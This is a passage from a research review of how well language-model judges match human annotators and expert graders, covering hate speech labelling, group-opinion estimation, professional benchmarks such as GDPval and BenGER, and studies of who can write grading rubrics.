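If the judge is right more than half the time, the score rises with the detector's true accuracy. A judge that is right on 70% of posts gives a detector with 90% accuracy a score of 66%, and one with 80% accuracy a score of 62%. The ranking is correct, but both scores are far too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4. If the judge is right less than half the time, the ranking reverses. Piot and colleagues used a different score, F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, so the formula fits their results only roughly. Even so, the DeepSeek model's kappa was slightly negative on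 the dataset where its ranking reversed.

However, neither real detectors nor model judges make random errors. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three models missed 36% of the hateful posts about Jewish people but only 11% of those about women. Suppose a judge labels 100 posts, and its only mistakes are ten hateful posts about a minority that it labels as not hateful. Measured against the judge's labels, a detector that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%, although its accuracy is 90%. A detector that catches all ten but makes five mistakes elsewhere scores 85%, although its accuracy is 95%. The random flips in the study ruled out such shared errors, so its rankings are probably too optimistic for real detectors and judges that miss hateful posts about the same groups.

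### Estimating what a group thinks

The models in these hate speech studies gave their own verdict on each post. They may do better when asked to estimate what share of a group would give a certain verdict. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Other people and a range of models then estimated what share of each group would call the comment toxic, without seeing any of the answers.

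The statistical argument for models rests on a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k estimates:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

μ is the bias, or how far the estimates are off on average. V is their variance, or how widely they scatter, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Collecting more estimates reduces only the last term, so it cannot remove a bias or errors that all the estimators share.

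One woman's label is an unbiased but high-variance estimate of what women think. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a single label counts as either 1 or 0, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging six women's labels reduces the error to 0.04. A model that always answers 40% is off by 20 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. This badly biased model is therefore as accurate as six women. Asking the model a hundred times wouldn't reduce its error, but averaging the labels of 24 women would reduce theirs to 0.01.

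In the experiment, one model estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Single estimates from the GPT models that Amin and colleagues tested were also more accurate than those from individual people, even members of the group. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would find a comment toxic. Many datasets, including those that Piot and colleagues used, have only three labels per post, and one good model can be as useful as a panel of that size for estimating a broad group's average opinion.

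The advantage shrinks when the model has little information about the group. In the data on chatbot safety, all 16 models made larger errors as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors do not always grow as the group narrows, though. Several models estimated the views of young men with little education more accurately than those of young people in general.

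A model can also get the averages roughly right by judging how toxic a comment is to people in general, without knowing how groups differ. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates identified the comments that men and non-binary people judge differently. Human estimates correlated with the real differences at 0.31, while those of several models, including Qwen3 32B, correlated at only 0.05 to 0.08. At low or moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people, but at high effort it did not. The evidence on non-binary people is less certain, because with 15 answers per comment the measured share could easily be more than ten percentage points from the true one.

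Reasoning can lead a model to answer a different question from the one it was asked. One comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not its target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues limit their claims to toxicity and chatbot safety and warn against extending them to moral or political questions without new tests.

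Estimating a group's average is also easier than reproducing its range of opinion. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness on a five-point scale, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but only one person, a woman, found the comment very offensive. The researchers compared the full spread of ratings from 23 open models with the spread from different groups of people. Without any demographic instruction, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ones.

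This doesn't contradict the results on averages. Occhipinti and colleagues had models play a member of a group, whereas Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage. Amin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models described a group's opinions better than they imitated its members, so anyone who wants a group's view from a model should probably ask for the percentage. They would still need answers from real members of the group to measure the estimate's bias. Amin and colleagues could measure the models' bias only because dozens of people had already labelled each comment.

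### Predicting an opinion and having a say

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of a town's residents would vote against a new road. The council still could not treat the prediction as a vote. Residents who vote have power over the decision, and they can also change their minds during the debate, object to the question's wording, or hold the council to the result. A prediction gives them none of these powers. Amin and colleagues accept this limit and write that in high-stakes settings, a direct decision by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

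The argument justifies less human annotation than it seems to. Crowd workers usually have no mandate to represent the groups they belong to, so replacing them with a more accurate estimate takes no power away from those groups. A researcher who only wants to measure how many women find a comment toxic just needs an accurate estimate. But when labels help decide which rules people will live under, such as which insults a chatbot may write, the people affected have a reason to demand that someone ask them, and a better model wouldn't weaken that reason.

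Accurate estimates also don't determine whose opinion should prevail. In the example with ten annotators, a perfect model would predict that everyone in the minority considers the 20 posts hateful and nobody else does. Someone would still have to decide whether the minority's opinion is enough reason to remove the posts.

### People who review model labels

Many projects keep people involved by having them check labels that a model has suggested. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Crowd workers labelled the themes in passages from community conversations, mainly ones in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, which were either listed as text, listed and marked as coming from AI, or already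 highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The table compares the New York results with and without GPT-4's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per passage | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
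| Passages with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 of 200 | 19 of 200 |

People took longer with the suggestions, but the extra time may have come from an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, two annotators took about 50% longer without model labels. They were making quick, intuitive judgements of emotion in short texts, which involve less to read and weigh.

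People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did not do measurably better on questions that tested their understanding. The suggestions also changed the results, moving "basing decisions on data" from the least common personal motive for vaccination to a tie for the second most common.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model found labels that people had overlooked in a large batch, such as one for a remark about vegetarian food. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for judging which labels were better. But the model's higher score is misleading either way, because the model helped produce the labels it was scored against. Suppose a model is right on 70% of cases and reviewers accept half of its mistakes. Those mistakes then make up 15% of the reference labels,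 and the model's measured accuracy rises to 85% although the model hasn't improved. Agreement between reviewers won't expose the problem, because seeing the same suggestions tends to make them agree more.

Developers of annotation tools have tried several remedies. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), reviewers see the model's label but must choose one themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This is probably too weak, because the crowd workers who saw suggestions as text also had to enter every label themselves and still followed GPT-4 closely. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so they have no single suggestion to defer to, but this can't help where both models make the same mistake. The most reliable method is used in *WhoSaidIt*, where annotators see the model's label only after recording their own. This loses most of the hoped-for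 time savings, since people have to do the whole task first.

The experiment used crowd workers and models from 2023 and 2024, and experts may be more willing to overrule a suggestion. Better models would make fewer mistakes for reviewers to accept, but reviewers may then check less carefully. Until someone tests this, people who create a validation sample should label it before they see the model's verdicts. If reviewers rarely overrule an automated grader, its developer can't tell from that alone whether the grader is accurate or the reviewers are deferring to it.

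## Benchmarks in which professionals grade the work

A computer can check a formal proof, and programmers can test code by running it, but legal memos, clinical advice and business analyses have no such test. Evaluating a model on this work therefore requires the judgement of people in the profession, or a model judge that reproduces it. Lawyers can often defend more than one conclusion, so a memo's quality depends on whether the writer found the right issues, weighed them sensibly and tied the law to the facts. The results of clinical and business advice come late, and in a single case they are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and a company that follows one strategy never learns how another would have worked out.

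### Comparing two answers or checking criteria

In blind pairwise grading, a professional reads a task and two pieces of work, without knowing who or what produced them, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Graders don't need a rating scale, and there is no maximum score because designers can always compare a model with a stronger opponent. But a win shows only that one piece of work was better than the other, which may have been poor.

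*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used this method to compare models from several companies with professionals in 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into tasks that take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, and each comparison took more than an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person at an hour each.

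The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, because the experts were also grading style.

Rubric grading shows what is missing from a piece of work, and each verdict takes less judgement than an overall comparison. However, the score depends on how the designers combine the verdicts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 88% of the criteria for business school questions, but met every criterion on only 51% of the questions. A rubric may also miss a false statement if no criterion covers it.

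### The automated grader in GDPval

Because expert grading was so slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also built a grader from GPT-5. For each comparison, a grader gives 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A is the automated one, their agreement is

1 − |H − A|

If one grader calls a comparison a tie and another calls it a win, that counts as half agreement. On average, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

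Under simple assumptions, the gap of five percentage points in agreement corresponds to a larger gap in accuracy, because two graders choosing at random would already agree half the time. Suppose that there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and graders make unrelated errors. If each expert picks the better piece with probability q, two experts agree at a rate of q² + (1 − q)². An agreement of 70.8% then means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. To agree with the experts at the observed rate, the automated grader would have to be right about 74% of the time, which is eight points lower. Even a flawless grader would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time. In reality, the experts also considered layout and style, so some of their disagreements probably had no right answer.

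The grader's agreement with experts was below its average when it assessed work from capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour answers like their own. Experts also agreed with each other less about strong models than about weak ones, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. This matters for supervision because grading gets harder for both experts and automated graders as models improve.

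Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 tasks out of these figures because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech. Better tools could fix these failures without improving the grader's judgement. The researchers did not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. It used a model from 2025, so its 66% is weak evidence of what a judge could achieve at the end of 2026.

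More recent benchmarks use both methods. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians blindly compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to 620 real questions from doctors, with each physician judging questions in their own specialty. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. In legal and business benchmarks from 2026, a model instead grades every answer against a rubric, and people check a small sample.

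### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a person, which an agreement rate does not show. The test requires at least three annotators and a sample of 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose three lawyers, Anna, Ben and Carla, each mark 100 memos as sound or unsound, and a model marks them too. The test first leaves Anna out and treats Ben's and Carla's marks as the standard. For each memo, it compares the model's mark and Anna's mark with that standard. When the marks are yes-or-no, it measures agreement as the share of Ben and Carla who gave the same mark. When they are numerical grades, it uses the typical distance from Ben's and Carla's grades.

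On each memo, whichever of the model and Anna matches Ben and Carla better scores a point, and both score if they tie. Suppose that, out of 100 memos, they tie on 80, the model does better on 8 and Anna does better on 12. The model's rate is then 0.88 and Anna's is 0.92.

The test then allows for the fact that a model is cheaper than a lawyer. It subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's rate, and the model wins against her if

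ρ(model) > ρ(Anna) − ε

by a margin too large to put down to chance. Here ρ stands for each one's rate. The recommended allowance is 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With an allowance of 0.2, the model needs to beat 0.72. Its 0.88 is clearly higher for a sample of 100 memos, so it wins against Anna even though she matched her colleagues slightly better.

Finally, the test repeats the comparison with Ben left out, and then with Carla left out. It requires stronger evidence than it would for a single comparison, because repeated comparisons give the model more chances to win by luck. The model's winning rate, ω, is the share of people it beats. It passes if ω is at least 0.5, which with three lawyers means beating at least two.

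A pass means the model is a reasonable substitute for one annotator given its price, which is weaker than showing that it is as good as a person. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators are inconsistent, for the same reason that some models agreed with the political science students more than the students agreed with each other. In the original experiments, closed models such as GPT-4o passed on eight of ten datasets.

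### A judge that passed on human answers and failed on model answers

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to exam answers in German law. A student has to state the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and draw a conclusion. This fixed structure suits a rubric, and the study's rubric has ten parts worth 100 points in total. Graders still differ widely. In an experiment the paper cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

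For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one answer by a person without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing its origin, and the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. The person who wrote each case also graded the answers, knowing the intended solution. Grades from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the blind reviewers' mean by about 11 points on average, but were neither harsher nor more lenient overall.

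One version of the test compared the judge with each blind reviewer on how close their grades came to the author's. The judge's winning rate was 0.60 on human-written answers and 0.00 on model-written ones. The rate also dropped for the other five judges, which came from several companies, so a preference for models of the same family is unlikely to explain the drop.

The winning rate of zero is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks, because the sample was tiny. Each reviewer graded about nine of the 15 model-written answers on average, so the judge had to come closer than a reviewer on roughly seven of the nine for the test to count a win. The pass on human-written answers is just as uncertain, since the plausible range for that winning rate is 0.15 to 0.95. When the blind reviewers were the standard, only GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on human-written answers, and the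 other four judges failed.

But other results suggest that the difference is real. The correlation between the judge's grades and the blind reviewers' (1 is a perfect match) was 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.64 on model-written ones. It also fell for several parts of the rubric, including whether the answer found the right legal issues and whether it reached the right result. Nagl and colleagues point out that fluent writing can hide a missing step in a legal argument, which may be a bigger problem in text from models. They also found disagreement where an answer reached its result by a different route from the reference solution.

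A developer who uses a judge to supervise AI will mostly have it grade AI systems' work. Testing the judge on human-written answers, which are often easier to find already graded, could make it look more reliable than it is.

As in the hate speech tests, the judges ranked whole systems more reliably than they graded single answers. All six put the study's 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, though a mistake they all share could still distort that order.

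### Clinical studies with high agreement

Model judges can match physicians on model-written work when the criteria are narrow enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians split each expected answer into small criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. An automated grader and three physicians then gave 1,296 separate verdicts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to questions about laboratory reports.

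The grader's agreement with the majority of the three physicians was 0.861 (kappa). The researchers also compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician settling any disagreement between those two, and the average kappa was 0.810. The two figures use different standards, but each standard is in effect a vote of three, so the comparison is fairly even. The table shows the F1 scores for different kinds of criteria.

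| What the criterion covers | Automated grader | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Finding the relevant patient information | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Finding the relevant medical evidence | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recommending what to do | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Spotting critical errors | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The grader and the physicians both scored highest on calculations and lowest, or nearly lowest, on applying evidence to a patient. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores on evidence partly to ambiguous cases and warn against treating the grader's higher scores there as an advantage. Physicians did better than the grader only at spotting critical errors. That difference is well within the margin of error, but developers should check this kind of criterion separately because missing a critical error could do more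 harm than any other grading mistake.

Two other studies gave judges similarly narrow questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether a clinical summary contained a given fact. On one system's summaries, their kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician. On another system's summaries, the models' kappa was only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four clearly defined categories and agreed with physicians 93% of the time.

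### Clinical studies with large gaps

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much less agreement. Six clinicians and five model judges rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and the best combination of judges met it on five.

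Some of these gaps look easy to fix. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight, so a developer could match their averages to the clinicians' by shifting the scores. This wouldn't work for demographic bias, because the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score on that criterion, including answers in which clinicians saw a high potential for bias. Any adjustment would still leave those answers with the same score as unbiased ones.

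The clinicians were also biased towards their own group, favouring answers written by other clinicians more strongly than the models favoured answers from their own family. But three of the five model judges preferred long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did. The models agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, and agreement between models and clinicians was lowest. A panel of models may therefore agree on a view that clinicians reject.

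These results contrast sharply with those of HealthBench, which reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it examined. Williams and colleagues suspect that the type of rubric matters. A HealthBench criterion might be whether an answer names a certain medicine and dose, while graders in the Rwandan study rated how well the whole answer agreed with medical consensus. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the rubric, because the two studies also used different models, settings and definitions of a match, and the prompts in the Rwandan study contained no local guidelines or worked examples.

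*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues in which more than 400 physicians rated model answers on real cases. The physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

Bokov and colleagues tried to close such gaps by tuning a judge's instructions separately for each criterion. The judge, an open model from OpenAI, rated second opinions on difficult cases on a scale from 0 to 3. On cases not used in the tuning, its ratings differed from physicians' by an average of 0.50 points for the management plan but 1.67 for the final conclusion. The second figure is worse than a judge would get by always answering 1.5, which could never be off by more than 1.5 points. However, the 1.67 seems to include a penalty for cases that the judge failed to score, so its actual ratings may have been somewhat better.

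The criterion for the final conclusion combined several questions, including whether the conclusion was clear, whether the diagnosis was right and whether it expressed the right amount of doubt. Tuning roughly halved the error for factual accuracy, from 1.22 to 0.63, but did not reduce the error for the conclusion and left the error for safety at about 1 point. This check used at most 30 cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but better instructions clearly helped with some criteria more than others.

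### Business analyses

There is less evidence in business that an automated judge can replace professional graders. Patel and colleagues turned instructors' solutions to 238 business school cases into rubrics for 615 questions, and a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. Three people who had graded business students checked a sample. They wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before they saw any automated score.

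The automated scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ones, but this figure comes from only ten answers that all three people graded. With ten independent answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The people also used their own rubrics, so the figure reflects differences between the rubrics as well as in how the graders applied them. Two good graders could disagree because one rubric gives credit for a financial calculation and the other for a discussion of competitors.

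When the graders then saw the automated scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred the automated score to their own or thought the two were equally good. They had already scored the work themselves, so these answers are more credible than approval from reviewers who see the model's suggestion first. But graders expect to differ on this kind of work, so "acceptable" is a low bar.

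As in the legal study, rankings of whole systems were more stable than individual grades. Patel and colleagues had three small judges from different companies grade the same three models. The judges produced the same overall ranking, but they ranked the models identically on only 35% of individual questions. A company could therefore rely on such a judge more confidently to choose between models than to decide whether to send a particular report to a client.

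### Where judges match experts

The table compares kappa scores from the clinical studies. The scores in the first three rows measure agreement with a panel's verdict, while the rest measure agreement with the ratings of individual doctors, which are less consistent and so tend to produce lower scores.

| What the grader decides | Model judge | Individual expert |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary contains a given fact (*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
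| Whether an answer meets a specific criterion (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Whether it applies evidence correctly to the patient (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Whether an answer about eye care is accurate | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Whether an answer about eye care is complete | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| How good an answer is on general scales from 1 to 5 (Williams and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.32 |

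Judges did best with specific criteria. The review *Artificial Authority* reaches a similar conclusion about healthcare, finding that judges come close to clinicians when a rubric asks about properties that anyone can observe in the text. It reports that judges are harder to validate on qualities such as harm and empathy, because annotators disagree about them.

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* had one judge and two doctors rate the same sample of answers about eye care. The judge agreed with the senior doctor as closely on empathy as on accuracy (0.79 for both), and more closely than the two doctors agreed with each other. It did worse than the doctors only on completeness. How well a judge does therefore doesn't depend simply on whether a quality is objective or subjective. A grader can look for signs of empathy in the text, but to judge completeness it has to work out what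 the answer should have said. A rubric that listed the necessary points would give it that information.

Judges also tend to do better when a verdict takes only one or two steps of reasoning, such as checking a calculation or finding a fact. Deciding whether evidence applies to a patient takes more, because the judge has to combine the patient's details with the limits of the evidence. In the German law study, however, agreement was lowest on terminology and formal correctness, which need little reasoning but seem to leave room for personal taste.

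High agreement among experts is the third good sign, but this is partly because disagreement among them limits the score any judge can get. Experts may also agree on something that the judge misses, as with completeness in the eye-care study. A developer therefore needs to measure how well experts agree with each other and with the judge on each criterion, using the kind of AI-written work that the judge will grade. An average across criteria could hide a complete failure on one, such as demographic bias.

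Breaking a vague standard into specific criteria can make a judge more reliable, but someone has to know which criteria matter. Physicians wrote the criteria for the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. In the business study, a model derived them from solutions that instructors had already written.

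## Tests of who can write the grading criteria

A model judge that applies a rubric well may still be unable to write one. A grader applying a rubric compares an answer with requirements already stated, but whoever writes the rubric has to work out those requirements, including ones the user never mentioned. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

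### The same answers with different rubrics

The example comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests the two skills separately. It contains 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. Every request also has a human-written rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria. Two annotators wrote criteria independently, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined them.

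One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The rubric written by a human required an answer to point out the missing information, avoid calculating from guesses and ask the user for the details. One written by a model checked the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumed, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. At 3% a year, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, but at 5% it grows to about 519,000. Still, some users might prefer a rough estimate with a stated assumption over being asked for the rate.

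Each model had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the rubric written by people. The table shows how often some of the models picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
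| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, some judges did worse than chance (50%) because the researchers had chosen many pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for instance by being longer. Most judges gained only a little from writing their own rubrics and ended up at around 58%. Human rubrics raised accuracy by another 22 to 28 points, most often by about 27.

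A smaller experiment on 100 of the pairs also varied who did the grading. Two people picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. Replacing the human rubrics with Gemini's lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while replacing the human graders with Gemini lowered it by seven to nine. On these pairs, the model was much worse at writing criteria than at applying them.

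### What the model rubrics got wrong

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using two measures. Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that the model's rubric also contains. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's criteria that match no human one. If, for example, a human rubric has five criteria and a model's has ten, three of the model's criteria might match human ones, with two of those three matching the same one. The model's rubric then contains two of the five human criteria, so recall is 40%. Its other seven criteria match no human one, so the hallucination rate is 70%.

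These figures are approximate. Five methods of prompting a model for a rubric had recall of 26% to 54% and hallucination rates of 54% to 76%. Sampling more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. It reached 64.5% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

The name "hallucination" is misleading, because the measure also counts sensible criteria that the human rubric lacks and criteria that are much broader than their human counterparts. When another model rated how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest score to only 18% of the model-written criteria, compared with 10% of the human ones. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence against the model rubrics than the hallucination rate.

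The gap was widest on safety pairs, where accuracy was 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and about 90% or more with human-written ones. In one case, a user asked for explicit content about a real celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric rewarded the answer for supplying the details. But the prompts for writing rubrics contained no policy on what to refuse, so the model may have lacked information more than ability. Adding a written policy might fix much of this problem without a better model.

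### How far the result extends

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs with complicated requests, misleading style or faulty reasoning. They found some of these pairs by using errors in model judges' reasoning. Several of the judges were also small or old, though the gap was as large for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-4o mini. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-5.4 reached only 60.3% with its own rubrics. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

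Another concern is that the test scores human rubrics against human preferences. The preferences came from earlier datasets and the rubric writers had not seen the answers, so the test isn't circular. But both groups may share habits, such as preferring answers that ask a question over answers that make an assumption. The test measures how well criteria predict what people prefer, which may differ from what helps them most. The human rubrics also had two authors and a reviewer, while a model usually wrote its rubric in one attempt.

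Experts' rubrics also have faults. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), the expert rubrics for one set of financial research tasks list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) left chemistry tasks out of their tests in *Rubricon* because the expert rubrics contained vague criteria and inconsistent rules on numerical precision. So when a model's rubric differs from an expert's, the model's is not always worse.

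A model can also write sensible criteria that don't suit the purpose of the test. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and model rubrics for students' short answers. On one set of tasks, the human rubrics focused on how many scientific questions a student posed, while the model's rubrics rewarded depth of understanding. Grading on those tasks was mostly less accurate with the model's rubrics. Even a very capable model would need someone to explain what the exercise was meant to teach.

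### Methods that improve model-written rubrics

Developers have a strong reason to automate rubric writing, because a set of expert rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. One approach is to show the model what experts wrote for similar cases. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics for HealthBench questions after reading physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%. However, its rubrics became more repetitive.

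In one case, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if complications arose. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria, most of them general, and gave five the wrong sign. For instance, an answer would have lost five points for *avoiding* advice to manage complications at home. With examples, only one of 12 criteria had the wrong sign, and the rubric covered practical matters such as preparing for transport. It still lacked the physicians' penalty for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. Reversed signs probably explain some of the small model's poor results, and a simple check could catch them.

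Rubricon can work without any expert material. A model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. For each criterion *c*, it calculates

e(c) = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak ones pass, e(c) is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The model then adds criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad answers and looking for faults that the rubric doesn't cover. It removes criteria that weak answers pass clearly more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Comparing strong and weak answers can't reveal a requirement that both models overlook, such as rest breaks on the walking tour, so the method must rely on the added criteria to cover it.

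*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repeatedly finding and fixing gaps in a rubric. A model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, a separate judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers.

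Sun and colleagues instead learn criteria from people's choices. For each of about 36,600 pairs of answers, a model proposes criteria that separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. The system collects these criteria, learns which ones matter for which requests, and picks six for each new request. The table shows results for all four methods, but scores in different rows aren't comparable.

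| Method | Human material behind the rubrics | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRAG (Dhole and Agichtein) | Physicians' rubrics for similar questions | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Rubricon (Tkachenko and colleagues) | Expert answers or reasoning on two of four test sets, none on the others | Rank correlation with scores from expert rubrics | 0.36 | 0.43 |
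| RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) | None | Pairs ranked correctly | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| Support Vector Rubrics (Sun and colleagues) | About 36,600 choices between answers | RubricBench pairs ranked correctly | 59.0% | 82.8% |

Rubricon's correlation was 9% higher than that of the best rival method (0.43 against 0.39), but it still fell far short of human rubrics on RubricBench. It picked the preferred answer in only 59.8% of pairs, even with nearly equal scores left out. RubricArmor beat its best rival by about three points, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it on RubricBench. Six of their nine test sets covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, where a model that can solve the problem can often put the right answer into the rubric. Stronger models had less to gain, and GLM-5.1 improved only from 85.4% to 86.3% on one group of these tests. RubricArmor also depends on the judge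 that confirms each fault, because wrongly confirming one could add a bad criterion.

Only the method that learned from human choices came close to the human rubrics, which scored 83.1% with the same judge. On safety, it scored 84%, compared with 93% for the human rubrics. Its training data came from one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used for their pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the learned criteria may still reflect the same annotators' preferences, so the method might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

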